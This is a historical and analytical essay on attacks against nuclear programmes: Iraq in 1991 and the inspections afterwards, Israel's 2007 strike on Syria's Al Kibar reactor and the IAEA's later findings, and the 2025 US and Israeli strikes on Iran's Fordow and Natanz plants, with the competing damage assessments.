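At the ceasefire, the US Defense Intelligence Agency counted five of the eight known targets as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still working. This looked like near-complete success because the agency's list left out more than half the programme, and photographs of the eight sites could not have revealed the rest. Two days later, planners received a new list of nuclear targets in case the bombing resumed. Ash Sharqat, which aircraft had already hit, appeared as a nuclear site for the first time on that list.

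The CIA review rates the bombing as more effective. It counts 22 sites connected with nuclear or radiological weapons, finds that the war damaged 13 of them, and says that allied forces damaged or destroyed nearly all the major ones. The U.S. Air Force survey says that the bombing only "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a weapon. Both can be right, because the CIA was counting damaged sites, and much of the important equipment and material was no longer inside them. Iraq moved calutron parts and other machinery out of known sites, and some of the precision strikes hit nearly empty buildings. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff also moved irradiated highly enriched uranium from Tuwaitha to pits in the countryside (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). This uranium was among the material that Iraq could have used most quickly in a bomb, and its original location had been known for years.

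The coalition did not lack force. Its aircraft made about 970 strikes on nuclear, biological and chemical targets, most of them chemical, and used precision weapons in more than 40% of the strikes. The same survey reports that it took only about 280 strikes to shut down Iraq's electricity system, because the power stations were few, large, and impossible to move or hide. It also faults the planners for never seriously asking how Iraq might use deception and concealment to make bombing less effective.

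### The inspections after the ceasefire

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors powers that the IAEA had never had under ordinary safeguards. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, banned Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, material usable in them or the plants to make either. It gave Iraq 15 days to declare all the banned items it had. The IAEA was to take custody of all weapons-usable material and arrange for the other banned items to be destroyed or removed, and a new UN Special Commission could send inspectors to places that Iraq had not declared. The embargo on Iraq's exports, including its oil, would stay in place until Iraq complied.

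Iraq's declaration of 27 April listed some buildings at Tuwaitha, the works at Al Qaim and material that the IAEA already knew about. It left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and both centrifuge sites. Before the first inspectors arrived in mid-May, Iraqi crews had buried most of the calutron equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by lorry.

The second team tracked the equipment to military camps in June. Guards at the front gate of one camp kept the inspectors out while a convoy left by the back. Inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted to the calutrons in a much longer declaration, but still denied working on a weapon.

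Documents forced Iraq to drop that denial. In September inspectors seized a large cache of papers on the calutron programme, known inside Iraq as Petrochemical Project 3. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and kept them for about six hours. They later said they had used that time to remove everything on weapon design, but they missed a few documents that the inspectors had secured. These showed that Al Atheer's real purpose was to develop and produce nuclear weapons, and on 21 October Iraq admitted that it had built the site partly for that work.

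Inspectors had concrete poured into the sealed glove boxes at Tuwaitha where Iraqi scientists had handled plutonium. At the calutron and weapons sites, they supervised the explosive demolition of buildings with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space, and they destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. Most of this work was complete by November 1992. The last of the known weapons-usable uranium left Iraq in February 1994.

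Even these inspectors did not find everything. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges. The inspectors learned of the crash programme of 1990 only then, after four years of work in Iraq.

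### Would bombing alone have ended the programme?

The bombing halted the crash programme and wrecked the halls at Tarmiya, and Iraq could not have finished a weapon while the raids continued. But the effect might not have lasted long. Albright reports that Iraq is now believed to have tried to revive part of the nuclear programme after the ceasefire, until inspectors stopped it in May 1991. Iraq denies this, but it undoubtedly kept the reactor fuel, most of the calutron equipment, the centrifuge designs and the staff, so it could have started again with far more than it had in 1981.

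The CIA later estimated that Iraq could produce enough material for a bomb within five to seven years if sanctions and inspections ended. That estimate took account of what inspectors had already destroyed. Without inspections after the bombing ended in March 1991, Iraq would probably have needed less time, and outsiders would have known little about what it was doing. The U.S. Air Force's own survey concluded that, by mid-1992, inspectors had identified and destroyed more of the nuclear and missile programmes than the air campaign had.

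But the inspectors could not have done this without the war. Iraq accepted searches of undeclared sites because it had lost, and it continued to tolerate them because the embargo remained. The air campaign contributed more by helping to defeat Iraq's army than by hitting nuclear sites. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, there would have been no such inspections, and Albright thinks Tarmiya and later Ash Sharqat could eventually have come close to full operation.

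### The opposite mistake in 2002–03

Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted 573 inspections by 34 IAEA teams up to July 1997, excluding routine monitoring (*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687 (1991)*, 1997). The IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of the old programme and saw no sign that Iraq still had the physical means to make weapons material, but that it could not rule out small hidden items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors left in December 1998 and could not check again for almost four years.

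Without firm information, outsiders suspected that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear weapons, partly because of what defectors said. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998) reported that the UN Special Commission had received detailed information that Iraq was hiding every part for three bombs except the cores. Khidhir Hamza, the former Iraqi scientist whose earlier claims have proved doubtful, said that work on gaseous diffusion had continued and progressed in the 1990s. Even Albright, who had documented how poorly the calutrons worked, wrote in an October 2002 revision that the absence of inspectors raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards nuclear weapons. He acknowledged in the same passage that no evidence had emerged of Iraq buying bomb material abroad.

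That month American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented. Much of the case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were centrifuge parts, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets. The US government also claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

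Iraq had lied about nearly everything in 1991 and had hidden material until at least 1995, which made the judgement easier to believe. Analysts had once taken a lack of evidence to mean that there was little to find. They now took it as a sign of successful concealment, though neither inference was sound without people on the ground.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) counts more than 350 inspections in the first two months, with unhindered access. In January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of banned nuclear activity. In March he told it that the documents behind the claim about African uranium were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. According to Dawn, an official of Iraq's new science ministry told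 reporters in Vienna that September that there had been "nothing left" to revive. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

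## How was Syria's secret reactor found and destroyed in 2007?

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, went to the White House with photographs of a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. American agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons programmes a few years earlier, and President George W. Bush wanted to be sure before he acted. Israel bombed the reactor that September. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another.

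### What Syria was building

The reactor stood at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, it was thought to be a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, modelled on North Korea's 25-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon. This type runs on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. A rule of thumb is that such reactors make one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. A reactor of that size running 90% of the time would therefore make about 8 kg a year (25 × 0.9 × 365 ≈ 8,200 grams), which is one significant quantity.

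Iraq had wanted a reactor of this type before it settled for Osirak, which was less suited to making plutonium. Al Kibar also had no inspectors or cameras, because Syria had not told the IAEA about the reactor.

### How Israel and the United States found it

CIA director Michael Hayden said in 2008 that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear matters since the late 1990s, but that the depth of the relationship became clear only in the spring of 2007 (*Hayden on Al Kibar*, Arms Control Wonk, 2008). *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) reports that in the spring of 2004 the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between Pyongyang and Al Kibar and passed the file to Israel. Oleson relies mainly on journalists' books and articles, which disagree on some details.

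Israel was slow to follow this up. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, and David Siman-Tov write in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* (2018), published by the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, that Iran's programme took priority and information on Syria was thin. Dagan doubted his analysts when they reported in February 2004 that Syria had a nuclear programme. Yadlin has since put Israel's knowledge of the matter in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026).

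American satellites had photographed the building by 2006, but analysts did not recognise it as nuclear. It looked like a large plain box, and the Israelis called it the Cube. Syria had added outer walls to disguise a shape like that of the Yongbyon reactor. The building sat in a ravine, out of sight of nearby roads, with no air-defence missiles or visible guards.

The breakthrough came in early March 2007, when Mossad agents entered the Vienna residence of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, during an IAEA meeting and copied the contents of a computer. Some accounts place the break-in in London. The files included nearly three dozen photographs of the building at different stages of construction, some taken inside and some showing North Korean workers. Another showed Othman beside the head of the Yongbyon facility.

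That spring, Syrian crews also laid pipes for a massive cooling system down to the Euphrates. Satellites could see the pipes before the reactor ever ran. Hayden said, with the benefit of hindsight, that they would have left little doubt about the building's purpose even without the report from a "foreign partner" that first identified it. By late summer, the CIA thought the reactor could be close to operating, so analysts relying on the pipes alone would have had a few months to reach a conclusion and persuade their governments to act.

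### Sure of the reactor, unsure of the bomb

CIA analysts set out the evidence against each possible explanation for the building, including a power station and a water treatment plant, and found a reactor the hardest to refute. They also considered and rejected the idea that North Korea had built it for its own use, as a secret replacement for Yongbyon. A separate team assigned to challenge the finding concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor."

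In April 2008, US officials told Congress they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and medium confidence that North Koreans had helped to build it. They thought the reactor was unsuitable for research or for generating electricity, but they had low confidence that it was meant for a weapons programme because they had found no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium.

Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control specialist who had criticised the Osirak raid, was suspicious of how favourably Hayden's account portrayed the CIA. He accepted that North Koreans were involved, but thought that judgements of how much they mattered rested on the building's resemblance to the Yongbyon reactor, which was itself largely a copy of older designs. Syria might have been able to do more of the work alone than Washington assumed.

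Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush declined, proposing instead to expose it publicly and apply diplomatic pressure. Yadlin and Siman-Tov report that the two countries shared all their information and agreed on the facts, but disagreed about how urgent the danger was. Israel considered a reactor in a hostile neighbouring country an unacceptable threat in itself. American officials thought there was still time, since Syria would also need a reprocessing plant and a warhead that a missile could carry.

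Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) attributes Bush's refusal to attack to intelligence agencies that, after Iraq, would not support another major military operation based mainly on their own reporting. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, also opposed a strike by either country. American officials doubted that Israel's army could handle a war with Syria after performing poorly in Lebanon in 2006, and they feared being drawn into a third war alongside Iraq and Afghanistan. These objections would have applied even if analysts had found a reprocessing plant, so low confidence in a weapons programme probably explains only part of the refusal.

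### The strike of 6 September 2007

Israeli military intelligence estimated that the reactor would start in about two months. As at Osirak, the deadline for a strike was the start-up, because bombing a running reactor could have scattered radioactive material, in this case along the Euphrates valley. Israeli officials also worried that the discovery would leak as more people learned of it, giving Syria time to prepare.

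Just before midnight on 5 September, four F-15s and four F-16s took off under cover of an exercise over the Mediterranean. They flew north along the coast, turned east along the border between Syria and Turkey, and jammed Syria's air defences. Between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m. the pilots reported that they had dropped about 17 tons of explosives on the building, which was completely destroyed. Israel had used about the same weight of bombs on Osirak.

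Syria did not place missile batteries at the site because they would have drawn attention to the building, so secrecy was the reactor's only real protection. Once Israel knew what the building was, a few aircraft with ordinary bombs were enough to destroy it. Reports of the number of North Korean engineers killed in the raid range from ten to three dozen.

The aircraft attacked only the reactor. Yadlin said in 2026 that Israel had expected any uranium elsewhere in Syria to lose its value once the reactor was gone.

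### The silence afterwards

Israeli planners worried more about starting a war than about missing the target. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq did not border Israel, had no ballistic missiles that could reach it, and was already fighting Iran. Syria bordered Israel and had considerable offensive forces. But Israeli analysts thought President Bashar al-Assad would probably not retaliate if the attack was small and Israel did not claim it. To justify a war, Assad would have had to tell Syrians that their forces had failed to protect a reactor, and admit to the world that Syria had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He could avoid both admissions by staying silent, an option the analysts called his "room for denial".

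Israel therefore said nothing publicly. Olmert reportedly asked Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant but planned no further attack. Syria protested quietly about the violation of its airspace and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until March 2018.

The forecast proved correct, though Yadlin is describing a success of the service he ran, and Assad may have had other reasons to avoid a war with a stronger neighbour. The silence also made it harder to establish what Israel had bombed. Until the United States published its evidence in April 2008, outsiders had to rely on leaks and satellite pictures, and the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, was among those who doubted that the building had been a reactor. Syria used those months to remove the physical evidence.

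### What the IAEA could prove by 2011

Syrian crews cleared away the rubble, bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, thinks it "very possible" that they also set off explosions to hinder an investigation.

Syria allowed one inspection, on 23 June 2008. Despite the clean-up, inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles had come from Israeli bombs, but the IAEA judged from their characteristics that this was unlikely. Syria turned down requests to visit three other sites that the agency suspected of links to the reactor, and stopped answering its letters in August 2009.

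On 24 May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It based this on the building's dimensions, the layout of the site and its pumping equipment, the uranium particles, and inconsistencies in Syria's explanation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, had tried to corroborate the American photographs with publicly available evidence. The agency's board declared Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council, but Syria still did not cooperate.

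### What inspectors found in 2026

The IAEA learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors access to the suspected sites, and on 17 July 2026 it told the agency about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors went there in August. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material hidden inside (Liechtenstein 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

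Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, some 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the IAEA also concluded Syria had made the fuel itself at an undeclared plant. At another location, inspectors saw large quantities of stored graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Excavation at Al Kibar had uncovered cooling structures that matched those of a reactor.

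The rods were probably enough for the reactor's first load of fuel, since a reactor of Yongbyon's size holds about 50 tonnes. Grossi said the reactor was almost complete and only its fuel had yet to be loaded, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026). This supports Israel's view that the reactor was close to starting, but it does not confirm the two-month estimate, because the IAEA has not established when Syria made the rods, as Al Majalla notes.

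The agency also found signs of plans for reprocessing, the missing step that had kept American confidence low. It reported that Syria had used one of the three linked sites to store construction materials and had intended it for "planned reprocessing activities", according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). A reactor badly suited to research or electricity, together with plans to extract its plutonium, is hard to explain except as part of a weapons programme. But there is no public evidence that Syria ever built a reprocessing plant or separated any plutonium, and Grossi said that "intentions cannot be judged". American analysts may have found no plant in 2007 because Syria had not built one yet.

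On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). North Korea's part remains unexplained. In December, Pescali (2026) pointed out in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* that excavation was continuing and that no UN panel was left to track what North Korea had done.

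The 73 tonnes of natural uranium that the strike left behind contain about 510 kg of uranium-235. Half of that, recovered by an enrichment plant, would be enough for about ten bombs. Syria had no known enrichment plant, so Yadlin's assumption that the uranium would be worthless without the reactor held up, but it would have been a poor assumption in a country with working centrifuges.

### Why Syria did not start again

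Syria depended on foreigners for the most difficult work. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre told the broadcaster Al Sharq in 2026 that North Korea had supplied the most important part of the expertise and design, while Syria provided the site, security and infrastructure. Another said that Syrian staff did separate technical tasks without learning what the project was for. This helped keep the project secret, but probably also left few Syrians who knew how to rebuild the reactor. On 1 August 2008 Israeli naval commandos killed Mohammed Suleiman, the general who is thought to have run the project. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, still had Jafar Dhia Jafar after the Osirak raid and could build a large programme around him.

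Dependence on North Korea is not a complete explanation. US officials said in 2008 they had information that North Korean help continued after the raid. The fuel plant also lends some support to Lewis's suspicion that Syria could do more by itself than outsiders thought, though nobody has established how much North Koreans contributed to the plant.

But Syria had relied on a single reactor. Scott Kemp estimates that a small dedicated reactor takes five to ten years to build, so a replacement begun straight after the raid would have been ready between 2012 and 2017. Syria would have had to build it while foreign intelligence services and the IAEA were watching for one. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the jihadist group Islamic State later held the area around Al Kibar until 2017. The war can explain why Syria had no reactor by the late 2010s, but not why no replacement seems to have been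 under way in the three and a half years before the fighting began. The raid and the exposure that followed are likelier causes of that earlier inactivity.

### How much credit the strike deserves

If the reactor had started in late 2007 and run well, its fuel would have contained enough plutonium for one weapon by about the end of 2008. Syria would still have needed to build a reprocessing plant, extract the plutonium and make a working bomb. The IAEA's findings don't show whether Syria had a bomb design or how far any design had got. Syria might well not have finished this work before the civil war, so the strike may not have prevented a Syrian bomb.

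The strike more plausibly kept a working reactor out of the civil war, as Brookings argued in 2013, before Islamic State reached Al Kibar. By the spring of 2011, the reactor could have produced more than 25 kg of plutonium if it had run as designed. Even if Syria had never separated any of the plutonium, the dangerously radioactive used fuel would have been in a war zone.

Bush's diplomatic plan might have achieved the same result. Inspectors could have examined an intact reactor instead of a buried ruin, and Syria would have found it much harder to deny what it was. But diplomacy would have had to succeed within months, against a government that went on to obstruct the IAEA for most of the next 17 years. Syria could have loaded the fuel while diplomacy continued, after which an attack would have risked spreading radioactive material.

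The case for this strike is therefore stronger than for the Osirak raid. At Osirak, French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to make plutonium. Al Kibar had no such observers, and the only outsiders there were North Koreans helping to build the reactor. The strike is the main reason the reactor never produced plutonium, but the civil war may have done as much to keep Syria from getting a bomb.

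## What did it take to hit the buried halls at Fordow and Natanz in June 2025?

Al Kibar's only real protection was secrecy, and once Israel knew what the site was, eight aircraft destroyed it. Iran relied on burial to protect its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which had been public knowledge for years and which IAEA inspectors visited. Attacking Fordow took the heaviest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, a weapon no other country owns, and officials were still arguing about the damage a month later.

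### The two plants

Iran built Natanz in secret about 225 km south of Tehran, and its existence became public in late 2002. Its main halls lie under earth and concrete rather than under a mountain. Albright and Faragasso report in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that Iran had installed more than 18,400 centrifuges underground and about 700 in a pilot plant above ground. The underground centrifuges did most of the enrichment, to less than 5%. The pilot plant tested new designs and also enriched uranium to 60%.

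Fordow is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Albright and Faragasso trace it to the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons project of the early 2000s, under which Fordow would have enriched low-enriched uranium from Natanz to weapons grade. Iran shut the project down in 2003, but building continued at the site. Western leaders exposed Fordow in 2009, and Iran promptly declared it as a civil plant. On their first visit, inspectors saw pipework suited to weapons-grade production. Iran had removed it by their next visit, saying that the ceiling needed repainting.

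Fordow was designed for up to 2,976 centrifuges in two halls, about a sixth of the number installed at Natanz. It mattered despite its size because it could start from uranium that Natanz had already partly enriched. Iran used the plant to enrich uranium to 60%, and inspectors once found traces at 83.7%, according to Asia Times.

Estimates of Fordow's depth range from about 80 metres, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*, to nearly 90. Many military sites are deeper. The National Academies' *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets*, part of a 2005 study for the US government, counted about 10,000 hardened or buried sites in potential US adversaries' territory. Many of the command posts and missile tunnels among them were 100 to 400 metres deep, and a few were as deep as 700.

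### How far a bomb can go through rock

A penetrating bomb has a long, narrow steel case and is very heavy for its width. It strikes fast enough to bore into the ground, and a fuse delays the explosion until the bomb is below the surface, where far more of the energy passes into the ground as shock. The American GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator, weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes), and only the B-2 stealth bomber carries it. Scientific American puts its kinetic energy on impact at 800 to 900 megajoules, about that of a Boeing 747 touching down, concentrated on a tiny area.

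How deep the bomb goes depends mostly on what it hits. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), also the source of the count of buried sites, uses a formula fitted to decades of test drops. Depth rises with the bomb's speed, its weight per unit of cross-sectional area raised to the power 0.7, and a constant for the ground. The constant is 8 for silty clay, 1.3 for weak rock and 0.76 for medium-strength rock, so the same bomb at the same speed goes about ten times as deep in clay as in medium-strength rock (8 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 10.5).

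For a given cross-section and speed, depth increases with only the 0.7 power of a bomb's weight, so going 50% deeper takes nearly 80% more weight. More speed also helps, but an unpowered bomb can gain only so much as it falls, and a harder impact is more likely to wreck it before it explodes. Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote the 2005 study, says in Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025) that digging deeper is cheaper and easier than penetrating to that depth.

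The same article applies the formula to the GBU-57. The table compares the results with the figures in Scientific American and in Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon Designed Specifically for Iran's Hardened Nuclear Sites* (2025).

| What the GBU-57 has to go through | Published depth | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Silty clay | 80 m | Michigan Public's calculation |
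| Concrete or rock about as strong as a bridge deck | 60 m | Scientific American, citing a 2012 congressional briefing |
| Reinforced concrete | 60 m | Forecast International |
| Rock of unstated strength | 40 m | Forecast International |
| Medium-strength rock | 8 m | Michigan Public's calculation |

These figures are too far apart to settle what the bomb can do in a particular mountain, and the United States keeps its own figures secret. An American official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *The Threats Go Deep*, that publishing a penetrator's depth would just lead the other side to build deeper. Real rock adds more uncertainty because it is layered and cracked. Some test penetrators went 50% deeper than engineers had predicted, and gaps in the rock can turn a bomb off course. Still, none of the published figures for rock comes close to the 80 or 90 metres above Fordow's halls. Iran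 was also digging a newer site near Natanz, Pickaxe Mountain, which outside experts quoted in TWZ's *Iranian Underground Nuclear Facility May Be A Hard Target* expected to be 80 to 100 metres deep.

### Disabling a plant without collapsing it

An attacker may be able to stop a buried site from working without breaking into the hall, by damaging something the site depends on. American officials call this a "functional kill".

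Centrifuges are unusually vulnerable to shock because their rotors spin so fast that vibration can destroy them. A shock passing through the rock might therefore ruin centrifuges in a hall that is still standing. Distance protects them, because shock waves weaken quickly in rock. Cutting the power can also wreck centrifuges, and blocking the tunnels stops work by keeping out staff and supplies.

However, digging out a blocked tunnel is much easier for the owner than replacing wrecked centrifuges, and the centrifuges behind the blockage may still work.

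### Israel's attacks from 13 June

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, shortly before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the aim was to "eliminate" Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The attack was preventive. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) points out that Netanyahu presented no intelligence that the nuclear programme posed an imminent threat, and that neither Israel nor the United States showed that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

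The June 2025 campaign was also much broader than the raids on Osirak and Al Kibar. Besides attacking nuclear plants, Israel bombed missile sites, killed military commanders and gained control of the air. An Israeli ambassador said the strikes killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, nine of them in the opening attack, according to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS.

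The first attack on Natanz destroyed the above-ground pilot plant, the electrical substation, the main power building, the emergency supply and the back-up generators. Three days later, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no sign of a physical attack on the underground halls, although the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there (Grossi, in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). But Albright and Faragasso had noticed two or three small craters above the halls in satellite pictures from 14 June, and the IAEA soon concluded that Israel had used ground-penetrating weapons. Israeli officials were unsure how well those weapons had worked.

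Israel also attacked the parts of the programme that could replace what it destroyed. Its aircraft almost completely destroyed a factory at Karaj that made centrifuge components. They twice bombed the nuclear complex at Isfahan, where Iran prepared uranium for the centrifuges. The strikes there damaged a centrifuge workshop and a line for turning enriched uranium into metal, which a bomb core requires. Israel also probably destroyed the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, a possible future source of plutonium.

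Fordow was still undamaged on 16 June. Israel could fly over it but had no bomb that could reach the halls. Davenport infers that Netanyahu was trying to draw the United States into the war, since he had promised to eliminate a programme that Israel could not eliminate alone.

### The American strike of 22 June

Iran had nine days of open war to prepare before American bombers arrived, whereas Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had no warning. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Commercial satellites photographed lorries and bulldozers at Fordow on 19 June. Later pictures showed that Iranian crews had packed the tunnel entrances with earth.

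A satellite company told Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) that some of the lorries were probably carrying that earth (*Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear*). Others may have taken enriched uranium away. Albright and Faragasso mention another possibility, that Iran was bringing valuable items in because it thought Fordow was invulnerable.

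General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, described the operation the same day at a briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Some bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. Seven B-2s flew east from the United States for 18 hours, refuelling several times in the air, and met their escorts near Iran. Fighters went ahead to deal with Iranian aircraft and missile batteries. At about 2:10 a.m. Iranian time, the first B-2 released its bombs over Fordow.

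The bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s, 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz. This was the weapon's first use in war. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, and the whole attack lasted about 25 minutes. More than 125 American aircraft took part, and Caine knew of no shots fired at them. Israel's earlier attacks contributed to that by helping to open the route.

The United States dropped no GBU-57s on Isfahan. According to a congressional aide quoted in the Daily Herald's *Iran bomb damage intel suggests two nuclear sites not 'obliterated'*, its bunkers are deeper than Fordow's and under harder rock, and the Pentagon thought them "pretty much impenetrable". Missiles hit surface buildings instead. The attack blocked the tunnel entrances, but even the United States could only shut in whatever Iran had stored there.

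The bombs are also scarce. Forecast International reports that the United States had 20 in 2015 and estimates that fewer than six were left after the strike. The current stock is secret, so the second figure is a guess, but the attack may have used most of the bombs in existence.

Bombing the plants put people nearby in little danger. Iran reported no rise in radiation outside any of the three sites, although the IAEA thought toxic and mildly radioactive uranium compounds had probably leaked inside Natanz. The attackers therefore did not need to strike before the plants started operating, unlike at Osirak and Al Kibar, and Natanz had been running for years when they bombed it.

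### Fifteen years of preparation

Israeli pilots practised for about nine months before bombing Osirak. American preparations for Fordow began in 2009, when an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies underground targets for the Pentagon, first saw pictures of the site. According to Lopez (2025), in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*, the officer and a colleague spent 15 years studying the digging, the geology, the building materials and the equipment going in and out. Israel had also captured plans of the site drawn up for the Amad Plan, so the attackers knew a good deal about the inside of the hall, which satellites could not see.

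The agency was already developing the GBU-57 before 2009, as TWZ's *Everything We Just Learned About The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Strikes* points out, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* dates its flight tests to 2008–2010. Fordow therefore seems to have shaped the later versions of the bomb rather than inspired the first, although Caine said that the two began working on it with industry because they realised the United States had no weapon able to destroy Fordow. Engineers carried out hundreds of test shots, and for a time the programme used more supercomputer hours than any other in the country.

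Caine said most of the damage was meant to come from blast and pressure spreading through the open tunnels and destroying equipment. The planners did not expect the mountain to collapse onto the centrifuges. They could plan for blast damage only because they knew the layout so well. Because the attack relied mainly on blast, comparing the bomb's published penetration depth with Fordow's depth, as many commentators did that week, cannot show whether it worked.

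### What the first assessments concluded

Within hours, President Donald Trump said the sites had been "obliterated" (Jacobson, 2025, *Are Iranian nuclear sites 'obliterated,' as Donald Trump said?*). Two days later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, produced a classified report that was far less favourable, and it leaked almost at once. In July officials described a newer American review to NBC News, which reported the findings in *New U.S. Assessment Finds American Strikes Destroyed Only One of Three Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Lubold, Kube and colleagues, 2025). The table lists these alongside the main assessments from elsewhere, including one from Albright and Faragasso's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security.

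| Date (2025) | Who | Conclusion | Basis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June (Washington time) | President Trump | Enrichment plants "completely and totally obliterated" | Said within hours, with full confidence and no published evidence |
| 22 June | General Caine | Extremely severe damage at all three sites | Initial; final assessment still to come |
| 23 June | Grossi, IAEA | "Very significant damage" expected at Fordow | Inferred from the explosives used and the fragility of centrifuges; nobody could fully assess the damage |
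| 23 June | DIA | Programme set back a few months; centrifuges largely intact; Fordow's underground structure not destroyed | Low confidence; written within 24 hours |
| Late June | Institute for Science and International Security | Enrichment programme "effectively destroyed"; Fordow probably severely damaged or destroyed | Satellite pictures and site plans; more work needed on underground sites |
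| 25 June | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Several key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them | A source described as "historically reliable" |
| 29 June | Grossi, IAEA | Iran could enrich again in a "matter of months" | Iran still had the industry and the know-how |
| 2 July | Pentagon | Programme set back one to two years | Public statement |
| 17 July | Later US review | Fordow largely destroyed and enrichment there set back up to two years; the other two sites less damaged and perhaps usable within months | Anonymous officials; analysis continuing |

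Some of these conclusions are compatible because they concern different things. Ratcliffe was estimating how long Iran would need to rebuild particular facilities, while the DIA was estimating how long the strikes had delayed the programme. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* points out that Iran would not have to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon, so rebuilding could take years even if the programme was delayed by only months. Vice President JD Vance used a broad definition of "obliteration", arguing that the word applied even if Iran still had its 60% enriched uranium, so long as it could not turn that uranium into a weapon.

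The DIA's analysts were probably wrong to think that the centrifuges were largely intact. Natanz had lost its main and emergency power nine days before the American bombs fell, and losing power tends to damage centrifuges. On 26 June Grossi said the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer operational. The DIA may have been right that Fordow's halls were still standing, but Caine's planners had been aiming at the equipment inside.

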